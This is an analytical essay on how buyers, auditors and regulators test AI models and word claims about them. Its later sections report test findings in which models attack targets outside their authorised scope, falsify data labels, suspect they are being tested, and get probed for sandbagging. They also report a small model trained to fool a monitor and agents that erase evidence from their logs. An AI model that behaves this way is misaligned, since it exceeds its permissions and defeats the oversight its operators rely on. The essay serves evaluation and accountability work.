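The agency can keep back 100 closed cases for re-testing that the seller never sees. Checking the summaries takes about four and a half staff days each time. If the seller changes the model every month, re-testing takes around 53 staff days a year, more than half the staff time spent on the original pilot. The agency might use all 100 cases after a change of model and a smaller set after minor changes. It should budget for this work before signing, since a right to re-test is of little use without staff to do it.

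### Government rules and the staff to apply them

US federal agencies already have rules of this kind. According to Ho and colleagues, the rules are in two memos that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 to replace Biden administration memos. For "high-impact" uses, agencies must test AI under realistic conditions before deployment, assess its likely effects in writing and monitor it afterwards. Their contracts must allow for monitoring and regular independent evaluation. Sellers cannot stop an agency from "internally disclosing" test results, but it is unclear from the wording whether the agency may show them to an outside evaluator it has hired.

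For most contracts worth more than £5 million, whether or not they involve AI, the UK's Procurement Act 2023 as passed requires public bodies to set at least three performance indicators and to publish an assessment against them at least once a year. The Act took effect in February 2025. An agency could make the error rate on its held-back cases one of the indicators.

Ho and colleagues argue that US agencies would have a legal basis for continuing evaluation even without the AI memos. A 1993 law requires agencies to set goals and measure results, and a 2018 law requires them to plan studies of what works. Under federal purchasing rules, they can demand a prototype for testing and make contractors keep evidence that they meet quality requirements. Ho and colleagues want agencies to apply these laws and rules to AI, with controlled trials for the most important systems, because a test before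 purchase cannot show whether decisions improved or performance declined afterwards.

Their case that agencies have the authority is convincing, and it matters because a new administration can withdraw a memo more easily than Congress can repeal a law. But their examples suggest agencies can satisfy such laws without learning much. The US customs agency reported exceeding every target for a system that flags suspicious travellers and cargo, but none concerned false alarms. The Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI uses affecting people's rights in 2024 and mentioned none of them in its evaluation plan for 2025.

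Agencies also lack evaluators. The Treasury has over 100,000 employees, but fewer than five work full-time on evaluation. A central federal office had helped other agencies run more than 120 evaluations since 2015, but it no longer exists. An agency in this position could probably find caseworkers for a six-week pilot, but might struggle to find someone to design it.

### Outside assessment under the EU AI Act

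Many high-risk AI products in the European Union reach buyers without a check by an official assessor. The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if it has one of a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring or deciding who gets public benefits. An outside assessor, called a notified body, must check an AI system in a regulated product only if the law on that product requires it. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as facial recognition can need an outside check, and their makers can avoid it by fully applying official standards.

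The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, follows the same division. Its list of fields in which assessors can qualify includes regulated products and biometrics but not the other sensitive uses. If the assistant in the example counted as high-risk because it helps decide who gets benefits, the seller would assess its own compliance, and the agency's pilot might be the only independent check of the product.

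Even where the Act requires an assessor, few or none may have been designated yet. After the EU agreed the amendments, Team-NB, an association of medical device assessors, wrote that designation might begin in early 2027 if legislators acted quickly, and that it expected bottlenecks before the deadline. Some existing product assessors may check the AI requirements in the meantime, but they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. Buyers can look up an assessor in the European Commission's public register. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) notes that scholars are also concerned that these private bodies have contracts with the companies they assess.

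The amendments also postponed the rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. The delay was partly because the official technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated that month). It covers how a company manages quality, so meeting it would be little evidence that a particular product is accurate.

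If a system is in use before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the seller and the agency have until 2 August 2030 to comply with the Act. An agency that wants the Act's protections sooner has to put them in the contract.

Once the rules apply, the seller of a high-risk product must also have a written agreement with the supplier of the underlying model on what information and technical access the seller will receive. A buyer can already ask to see the relevant parts of any such agreement. The buyer should also ask whether the model's developer has ruled out high-risk uses. If so, the developer may have no duty to hand over documentation when another company adapts its system for a high-risk use.

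## Wording the conclusion: which claims to weaken and how

A buyer who cannot test a model has to rely on what others wrote about it, often in short phrases such as "independently audited" or "robust safeguards". The evaluators may have found something much narrower. Downgrading a claim means restating it in the strongest form the evidence supports. A good rewrite keeps everything the evaluators established, and some claims need no change.

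### What a conclusion depends on

Suppose an evaluator asks a model for help with a cyberattack and gets nothing useful. How much this shows depends partly on the evaluator's access, such as whether the filters were off, and on how many approaches the evaluator had time to try. Skill matters because a specialist may find a technique in an afternoon that generalists would miss in a month. The method matters too, since a model that does badly on written questions about hacking might do well with tools and a network to attack.

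Having plenty of one of the four resources does not make up for lacking another. A team that has a model's weights but nobody who can work with them can support no stronger conclusion than a team that can only query the model. An auditor should therefore identify which resource was most limited and word the conclusion to reflect that limit.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels as shorthand for how confident an auditor is in their conclusions. The levels don't measure how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

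| Level | Time | Access | Example of a conclusion it allows | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions through an API, visible reasoning, safeguards on or off, some internal information | Three weeks of API testing turned up no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment |
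| 2. Moderate | Several months or more | Partial access to the internals of key systems, safety documents, incident records, interviews across the company | The auditor repeated the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine any system or decision | Records of computing use rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampered hardware |
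| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several separate audit teams | Hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody designing the checks had thought of |

Audits at the first two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are much less likely to catch deliberate deception. At level 1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Level 4 is for cases where the parties have little trust in each other, such as checking that the United States and China are both keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

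Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 no earlier than 2027.

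Fortune (2026) described level 1 as similar to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. That slightly overstates how thorough those evaluations usually are, since Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice. UK AISI, for example, had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, well short of the few weeks expected at level 1.

METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 fits level 1 better. METR (2026) had 10 business days of API access with visible reasoning, but relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, an interview with one staff member and answers to a questionnaire. METR called the assessment preliminary.

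METR's later study of how fast research was accelerating at Anthropic came close to level 2 in time and access, but it covered only one question. A reader could reasonably treat it as level 2 evidence on that question but not as a level 2 audit of the company.

### Whether the claim matches the test

An auditor can also be confident in a claim that the audit didn't test. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, recommends asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested and whether the two match.

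The guide distinguishes a criterion, which people can measure directly, from a construct, which they cannot. Accuracy in arithmetic is a criterion and intelligence is a construct. If a model gets every sum right, that supports using it as a calculator but is little evidence about whether it is intelligent. The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often use to support inflated claims about a model's reasoning.

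The guide concentrates on claims about ability, but safety claims have the same problem. "Aligned", "safe" and "robust" are constructs. A 91.5 per cent refusal rate on a particular test is a criterion, and an auditor can report it as it stands. To call the model "robust", the auditor would need evidence that the test requests resemble what real attackers would try.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds rules for reporting the test itself. It distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how well safeguards hold and how models compare. Each kind of claim needs a different harness, meaning the scaffold, tools and instructions through which the model works. To compare models fairly, evaluators keep the tasks and budget the same and choose the harness in advance, whereas measuring what one model can do requires the strongest credible harness for that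 model. A fair comparison may therefore understate what every model in it can do.

OpenAI recommends calling a score a lower bound if it is still rising when the evaluator stops, as it was in AISI's cyber tests of GPT-5.5. Evaluators should also report how they checked for cheating, refusals, faulty tasks, answers that were in the training data and deliberate underperformance. These checks can greatly change a result. When METR discounted the tasks on which GPT-5.4 had cheated, its estimate of the model's time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6.

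OpenAI's reporting list covers the claim, the tasks, the system, the budget, the elicitation and these checks. It leaves out who paid the evaluator and who could edit the findings, which matters because outsiders evaluate OpenAI itself. OpenAI also does not try to settle how outsiders should test claims about misalignment.

### Seven questions for any claim

The following test combines these recommendations and can be applied to a system card, a sales document or an auditor's own draft.

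1. What did the evaluators test? Look for the tasks themselves, because a heading such as "cybersecurity" could cover written questions or a full simulated attack.
2. Which version did they test? The answer should identify the checkpoint and the safeguards, which some cyber evaluations deliberately lower, as OpenAI (2026) notes.
3. Who tested it? Readers need to know the evaluators' relevant skills, who paid them and whether the developer could change their text.
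4. For how long? Working days are a start, but hours of expert effort and the number of attempts are more informative.
5. With what access? This includes the rate limit, the model's reasoning and any internal documents.
6. What result would have contradicted the claim? If no possible result would have done so, the test does not support it.
7. What did they leave out? This covers risks they did not test, systems they did not examine and results they could not publish, with the reasons.

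The sixth question is easiest to answer if the evaluators write down, before testing starts, which result would contradict the conclusion. For example, they could write "We will report that the model crossed the threshold if it completes the attack once in 50 attempts", which leaves little room for argument afterwards. A developer that promises only to "consider the results carefully" can reach the same conclusion whatever the results are.

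The seventh is the hardest for an outsider. A fixed checklist helps, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used one called STREAM to compare how three developers reported their chemical and biological tests. But a checklist designed for one model's tests will not reveal that the company runs a riskier model elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor is right about the part they examined but readers wrongly apply the conclusion to the whole company. For instance, an auditor might find that the public chatbot is well controlled, while the company's staff use a version with weaker safeguards and broader permissions.

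A conclusion also needs a date and a condition for expiry. METR's (2026) summary of its work on Claude Mythos 5.2 is a good example. METR published it on 9 November but dated its observations to 23 September and identified the early snapshot it had tested. It then referred readers to its newer assessment, which drew on much more internal information. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have a certificate lapse or drop to a lower level when the model, its safety settings or how people access it changes materially.

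### Common claims, reworded

The rewrites in this table use invented figures. A real one would also name the evaluators and link to their report.

| Claim | Wording the evidence supports | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Independently audited" | "Three evaluators, whom we did not pay, tested the 4 May checkpoint for ten working days and read our risk report. They did not examine our security." | "Audited" does not tell readers what anyone checked, or against which standard. |
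| "Cannot provide dangerous help" | "In ten working days, with filters and safety training removed, four virologists did not elicit help above the threshold in our framework." | The evaluators tried only some of the possible prompts, tools and further training. |
| "Safeguards are robust" | "Four red-teamers spent 320 hours attacking the launch configuration and found no universal jailbreak for cyber requests." | How well safeguards hold depends on the attacker's skill, time and target. |
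| "No evidence of deception" | "Reviewers found no concealed actions in 2,000 runs of six scenarios. The model mentioned a possible test in 40 per cent of them." | Finding nothing means little unless readers know how hard people looked and whether the model suspected a test. |
| "Aligned" | "The model broke its instructions in 1 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent for its predecessor in the same eight scenarios. We do not know how far this carries over to real use." | Alignment is a construct, and the evaluators measured behaviour in particular tests. |
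| "Complies with its safety framework" | "From January to June the company kept four of the five commitments we could check. We did not judge whether they were adequate." | A company can keep weak promises, and some promises are too vague to check. |
| "Tested by the government before release" | "A government institute had access to one checkpoint for five working days and has not published its findings." | A model can be tested and do badly. |

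Developers sometimes partly qualify their own claims. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic described breaking its cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". This is better than "robust" because it makes clear that someone could succeed. Adding how many hours the testers spent and what skills they had would make it more useful, since what is extremely difficult for a student may take a professional a week.

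Claims about deception need particular care. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no sandbagging and no long-running strategic deception. This wording is sound because it names the method and the behaviour. But Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Shortening the first finding to "no evidence of deception" would contradict the second.

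Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which OpenAI describes in its playbook, shows why the last part of the fourth rewrite matters. Apollo Research led the model to believe that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of its abilities. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which is mildly reassuring. But in 52 per cent of the samples from this test condition, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, while none did in the comparison condition. The scores alone would therefore reassure a reader more than the evidence warrants.

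### A system-card passage put to the test

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its announcement described a new test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in "0% of cases". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appears to describe the same test in more detail.

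ExploitGym is a set of hacking exercises in which a model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden "flag". OpenAI took the hardest problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. According to the system card, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra mounted none.

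OpenAI therefore tested only whether the model would attack either of two planted services while stuck on an extremely hard hacking problem, which is narrower than "going beyond its scope". Both models ran without cyber safeguards, so the result concerns the models' own behaviour and not the protections around the product. OpenAI names the model in the passage but not the checkpoint.

OpenAI's own staff, who had an interest in a good result, built and ran the test. They designed it after the Hugging Face incident in July, so they had two months at most. They had better access than any outsider because they controlled the model and could read its raw reasoning.

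The test does well on the sixth question because one attack on a planted service would have contradicted the claim, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that a model could fail. The strength of the zero-attack result depends on the number of runs. GPT-6 Astra found the legitimate flag 1.3 per cent of the time, which requires at least 75 runs. No attacks in 75 runs would be compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 4 per cent, and more runs would lower that limit.

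The sentence in the announcement leaves out that GPT-6 Astra often reasoned about how OpenAI might be testing it, largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible. It also leaves out UK AISI's tests of a similar tendency. AISI gave the model hard simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as slipping harmful code into a simulated software project. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs.

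Both results can be correct, because the scenarios differ. AISI also could not tell how far the model's suspicion that the setting was simulated had influenced it. But a reader of the announcement could easily have believed that the model stays within its limits. The evidence supports this instead:

In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra worked on very hard hacking problems without its cyber safeguards and attacked neither of two planted services. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in about half of its runs. In a different simulation, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 12 per cent of runs, and in 0.4 per cent when its instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

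The system card comes close to this. OpenAI wrote that the zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary in real-world settings" and included AISI's findings. It expanded its discussion of the limitations on 9 September, six days after launch, so anyone who cites a system card should give the date of the version they read.

### A claim that needs no weakening

The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports an average success rate of 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 per cent. Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems.

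The claim "GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit serious vulnerabilities" needs no softening if the testers checked for cheating, because they saw the model do it. Adding "in limited testing" would wrongly lead readers to doubt the claim, when more testing could only have revealed more ability.

Irregular's other finding, that the abilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, does need to be stated with its conditions. Later that autumn, the same model solved AISI's hardened Zero Energy range. The targets were different, so AISI did not prove Irregular wrong. But anyone who had shortened Irregular's finding to "cannot attack hardened networks" would have had to withdraw the claim within weeks.

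### When to write "not assessed"

The auditor should write "not assessed" when nobody has evidence that bears on the claim, and should give the reason beside it. The label does not mean that the model passed or failed.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, so the accurate entry for that model is "not assessed by AISI". The reason it was withheld is less clear. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that Mythos 5 was also limited to selected US organisations, yet AISI could still test it. Anthropic's own simulations are useful but do not replace an outside test. They found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of Mythos 5.1 runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

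In other cases the evidence concerns a different version from the one released. AISI broke an earlier version of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards but could not verify the final version. OpenAI replied that its own campaign with outside red-teamers had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argued that the public still did not know whether the protections were good enough. The right entry for AISI's evidence is "launch safeguards: not assessed", with OpenAI's result reported separately as the developer's own.

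The phrase also fits when the team lacked a necessary skill or when there is no accepted method for testing a claim, such as the claim that a model has no hidden aims.

"Not assessed" is the wrong choice when evaluators learned something, however little. Apollo Research, which had declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6, had only three days with GPT-6 Astra but reported its results. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples at its higher reasoning settings. Apollo Research therefore warned that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Readers still learned that the model sometimes falsifies data, which "not assessed" would have hidden.

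If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can, rather than just write "not assessed". The company should first have a chance to explain the refusal, since it may have a legal duty to protect the information.

### Objections to careful wording

A minister or hospital manager who has to say yes or no may find a page of qualifications useless, and for some reports that complaint is fair. If the auditor lists 20 limitations and never gives a view, readers will either ignore the report or choose whichever sentence suits them.

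An audit report should give its conclusion first and keep only the qualifications that could change the decision, so that a decision-maker gets a best guess and the main reason it might be wrong. METR (2026) did this for Claude Mythos 5. It judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, although running the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks could not establish an upper limit on its abilities.

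Conditions can also be the most useful part of a finding. In AISI's simulation, stating explicitly whether GPT-6 Astra could use the internet cut its rate of attacks by a factor of 30, so a company that uses AI agents for security work has reason to do the same. Simply calling the model "safe" or "unsafe" would have left this out.

Short verdicts can mislead decision-makers too. Many people believe a financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, although auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues cite this "expectations gap" as a warning for AI. A stated assurance level may help, because it is nearly as short as "audited" and shows how much the auditor took on trust.

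The other objection is that careful wording puts developers who allow testing at a disadvantage. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra and then published an account of the model attacking simulated software projects. A rival that allowed no outside testing would have had no embarrassing findings to publish and could have called its model safe.

The unfairness comes from applying the seven questions only to developers who provide evidence. If a buyer asks both companies all seven, the rival's answers will all be "not assessed", while OpenAI can show what outsiders tried, what they found and how the model did under clearer instructions. More access also justifies stronger wording, so a developer that wants a stronger conclusion than "did not find in three days" can give the auditor four weeks. Companies should be able to correct factual errors in a draft and fix problems before publication, and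 the auditor can report the fix if there was time to test it.

Even so, the objection is partly right, because a headline about a model that attacked software projects will reach more people than a table with seven blank rows for a competitor. Auditors cannot counteract this with careful wording, but a large buyer can by refusing to treat an untested model as safe.

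## Getting more assurance from the same evaluators

Careful wording makes a claim match its evidence, but a buyer or regulator who needs a stronger claim needs stronger evidence. Recruiting more evaluators will take time, so most of that evidence has to come from people already in the field. They could do some of their work before the pre-launch rush, get more access to the company, or have software do more of the reading. The developer could also move the launch date.

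### Testing before staff use the model

A developer's own staff often use a model before the public does. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that tests timed for launch come too late for several risks. Before then, thieves could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or an AI agent could sabotage research while pursuing aims nobody gave it. METR recommended that developers forecast a model's abilities before training it and, at a minimum, test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use.

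Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research has since made a similar argument for bringing in outsiders during training. The Hugging Face break-in supports both arguments because OpenAI's models caused that harm during testing, not while customers were using them.

A developer could agree to give evaluators a checkpoint whenever a model in training passes a set score on an internal benchmark, and again before the model is opened to staff generally. The evaluators would run a short, fixed set of tests each time and save the deeper work for the final version. Two people spending five days on each of three early checkpoints would use 30 person-days, about a fifth of the 160 assumed earlier for a full risk evaluation. They would probably recover some of that time later, since a scaffold tuned on one checkpoint should need only small changes for the next.

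Early checkpoints would most help evaluators support claims that a model lacks an ability, because elicitation is usually the first thing they cut when time is short. They could also help with claims about behaviour. For example, a model might break its instructions in 5 per cent of runs before a stage of training and in none afterwards, but mention far more often that it is being tested. Evaluators who had only the final checkpoint would find no violations, but comparing it with the earlier one would give them reason to suspect that the model had learned to recognise the tests.

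Early testing is done on an unfinished model, so a finding that the model cannot do something may be out of date within weeks. Evaluators would still have to test the launch version. METR accepted this, calling testing before release likely necessary but not sufficient. Developers would also have to reveal something about their training schedules, which is a reason to use a small team under strict confidentiality.

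### Reviewing a company at intervals

Evaluators could also schedule their work independently of model launches. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into an assessment of the industry.

METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window ran for four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

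For a company that releases eight models a year, three reviews of 160 person-days each would take 480 person-days, compared with 1,280 for a full evaluation of every release. Evaluators could also stagger the reviews to avoid visiting every company in the same month. The reviews would mainly strengthen claims about company practice, and would cover models that staff use but the company never sells.

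Evaluators can do some reviews mostly by reading documents. SecureBio spent two months on a pilot review of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio reports that it received the unredacted text and 110 pages of further material, and that Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions. The review needed no testing window, so specialists could fit it around other work. Close reading can also catch plain mistakes. In another section of the same report, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

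A company could still release a much stronger model the week after a review. To guard against this, the reviewers could state when their conclusion expires, for example when a new model beats the best one they reviewed by an agreed margin on an agreed benchmark. The company would then have to give them a few days to test the new model before launch. Minor updates would take none of the reviewers' time.

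The terms of METR's pilot are harder to defend because any company could withdraw without the public knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its information. If six companies joined such a review and the two with the worst evidence left, readers would see four fairly good results and never learn that the other two had taken part. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Naming the participants at the start would reveal any withdrawals without using any expert time, although some companies might then refuse to join.

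The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, only as notice. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators do not have to wait for a launch or the next review. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing AI development. In a passage that Gyges quotes, he proposed that every leading company give a team such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for other companies.

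On 15 October Anthropic announced that the arrangement had begun. Six METR employees received company hardware, desks and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment team has. 春夏冬 lists the main exclusions as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic encouraged its staff to speak to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. An enforceable contract binds the team and separates its work from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

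Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. In October METR was the only one in the third.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever Anthropic selects for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Anthropic cannot block publication but can require redactions in agreed categories. The evaluator can say whether they were justified |
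| 3 | Roughly what an employee sees, including training and safeguards in operation | Much the same as in tier 2 |

Anthropic has the final say on whether information falls into one of the agreed categories. METR may state publicly what access it had, and readers should look for that statement, since it may be their only sign that something important is missing.

Embedding evaluators in a company helps most with checking claims about the company's practices. An auditor who receives a list of monitored systems cannot easily tell what is missing from it, whereas someone who uses the company's internal tools every day may come across an unlisted system. Embedded evaluators can also examine how a model behaves in real work, which helps them check claims about its behaviour outside tests.

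But six full-time people use nearly twice as much expert time per developer as the earlier estimate for periodic work. A company might get much of the benefit from two permanent evaluators who call in specialists when they find something they cannot judge.

#### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

Gyges argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too dependent on its permission. Gyges notes that only some of METR's roughly 35 employees work on evaluations, while Anthropic has thousands of staff. Six people cannot watch a company that large, but auditors of any big organisation work from samples and records. They can catch a broken promise if the records are complete, though they could easily miss one that somebody was hiding.

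The argument about METR's closeness to AI companies is stronger. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. The article also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

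None of this shows that METR softened a finding, and its published criticism of Anthropic suggests otherwise. But readers who cannot see the redacted evidence have to trust METR's judgement, so they have good reason to ask about its ties. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. This would take little of its researchers' time and give METR a better answer to critics than its own assurances.

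METR's account of the pilot with four companies provides some evidence for the third argument. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had affected its decisions, including the offer of a silent exit and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main conclusions. METR stood by those conclusions, but an evaluator that could not lose its access would have had less need to make such choices.

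Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators with bank examiners. Banks know more about their own risks than outsiders do, so governments place examiners inside the largest ones. Embedded evaluators resemble these examiners in their access, but much less in their authority. Gyges objects that bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot opt out of supervision, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. However, METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners usually have to keep theirs confidential.

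Companies could give evaluators some of that security by contract. For example, a company could agree to a fixed two-year term, six months' notice before ending it, and the evaluators' right to publish a statement when they leave. The company could still break the agreement, but the evaluators could make that public.

Funding can also compromise evaluators' independence. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, but explains that neither kind of fund exists yet. Accenture is large enough that one client's fees may not make it dependent, but the team doing the work could still have a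 strong interest in keeping the client.

#### Who else can see the evidence

METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full version.

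Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) repeated the company's earlier reason, that the missing information could speed up other developers. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's request would mostly resolve Anthropic's stated concern about helping competitors if the committee kept the document secret, though Anthropic could still worry about leaks. The committee would also need an adviser able to judge the evidence, but one expert could check METR's reasoning in days, even though METR spent roughly 140 person-days producing it.

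### When employees talk to evaluators

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

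The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and that the company had said the problem was how Korbak did it. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

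Outsiders lack the evidence to decide between these accounts. A company must be able to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, and not every disclosure to an evaluator about safety is acceptable. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who are unsure what they may disclose will probably say less. An evaluator may then hear fewer concerns and wrongly conclude that employees have fewer.

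Before evaluators arrive, the company should tell staff in writing what they may share, through which channels, and whom to ask when unsure. Anthropic's short list of exclusions is a reasonable model, because staff can assume anything not on the list is allowed. The evaluators could also have the right to hear about any disciplinary case that involves contact with them. These rules would take little of the evaluators' time and could make each interview more useful.

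### Letting software do more of the reading

Evaluators already use AI models to run scenarios and read transcripts. They can save much more time this way if they also measure what these models miss.

Suppose a test produces 10,000 transcripts and a person can read 30 a day. Reading them all would take 333 person-days. If an AI reader flags 200 as suspicious, people can read those plus 300 chosen at random from the other 9,800, which takes about 17 person-days. If none of the 300 contains misconduct, up to 1 per cent of the unflagged transcripts, or about 98, could still contain some. The evaluators could not estimate this upper limit by reading only the flagged transcripts.

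This mainly helps with claims about how often a model does something and whether a new version is worse than the last. Such comparisons need tests that others can repeat. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests important alongside access and expertise, according to EconoTimes.

The model being checked may fool the AI reader. METR reported in 2025 that a model with 8 billion parameters could learn to fool a monitor based on GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates to be about 25 times larger. The small model had trained directly against that monitor, which a model in an audit would not normally have done. METR also found that more capable models were both better monitors and better at evading monitors, so a newer reader may not give the evaluators a lasting advantage.

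Evaluators can test the reader by planting transcripts of known misconduct among those it reads. If it catches 57 out of 60, its estimated miss rate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 14 per cent. The test does not show how well the reader would catch kinds of misconduct nobody has thought of, which is one reason to keep the random sample.

The logs also have to be genuine, because an agent that can edit its own log can remove evidence before people or software review it. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect the tools that record what AI agents do as carefully as their most important security systems.

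### Training and accrediting auditors

Experienced evaluators could also spend some of their time training others. Coaching two newcomers for a day a week over six months would take one evaluator about 26 days. A newcomer who then stayed in the field for a year would provide around 215 days, so the coaching would add more evaluator time than it used even if the other newcomer left. Trainees could practise on public models, which wouldn't require clearance from a developer.

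An accreditation body would then confirm that people or firms can do a particular kind of audit. It could set practical tests with known answers, for example by removing one AI system from a company's monitoring records and seeing whether a candidate notices. Trainers can already teach from some standards, including the AEF-1 standard and the STREAM checklist, both of which METR staff contributed to. Other rules are too vague to teach. For instance, Charnock and colleagues point out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

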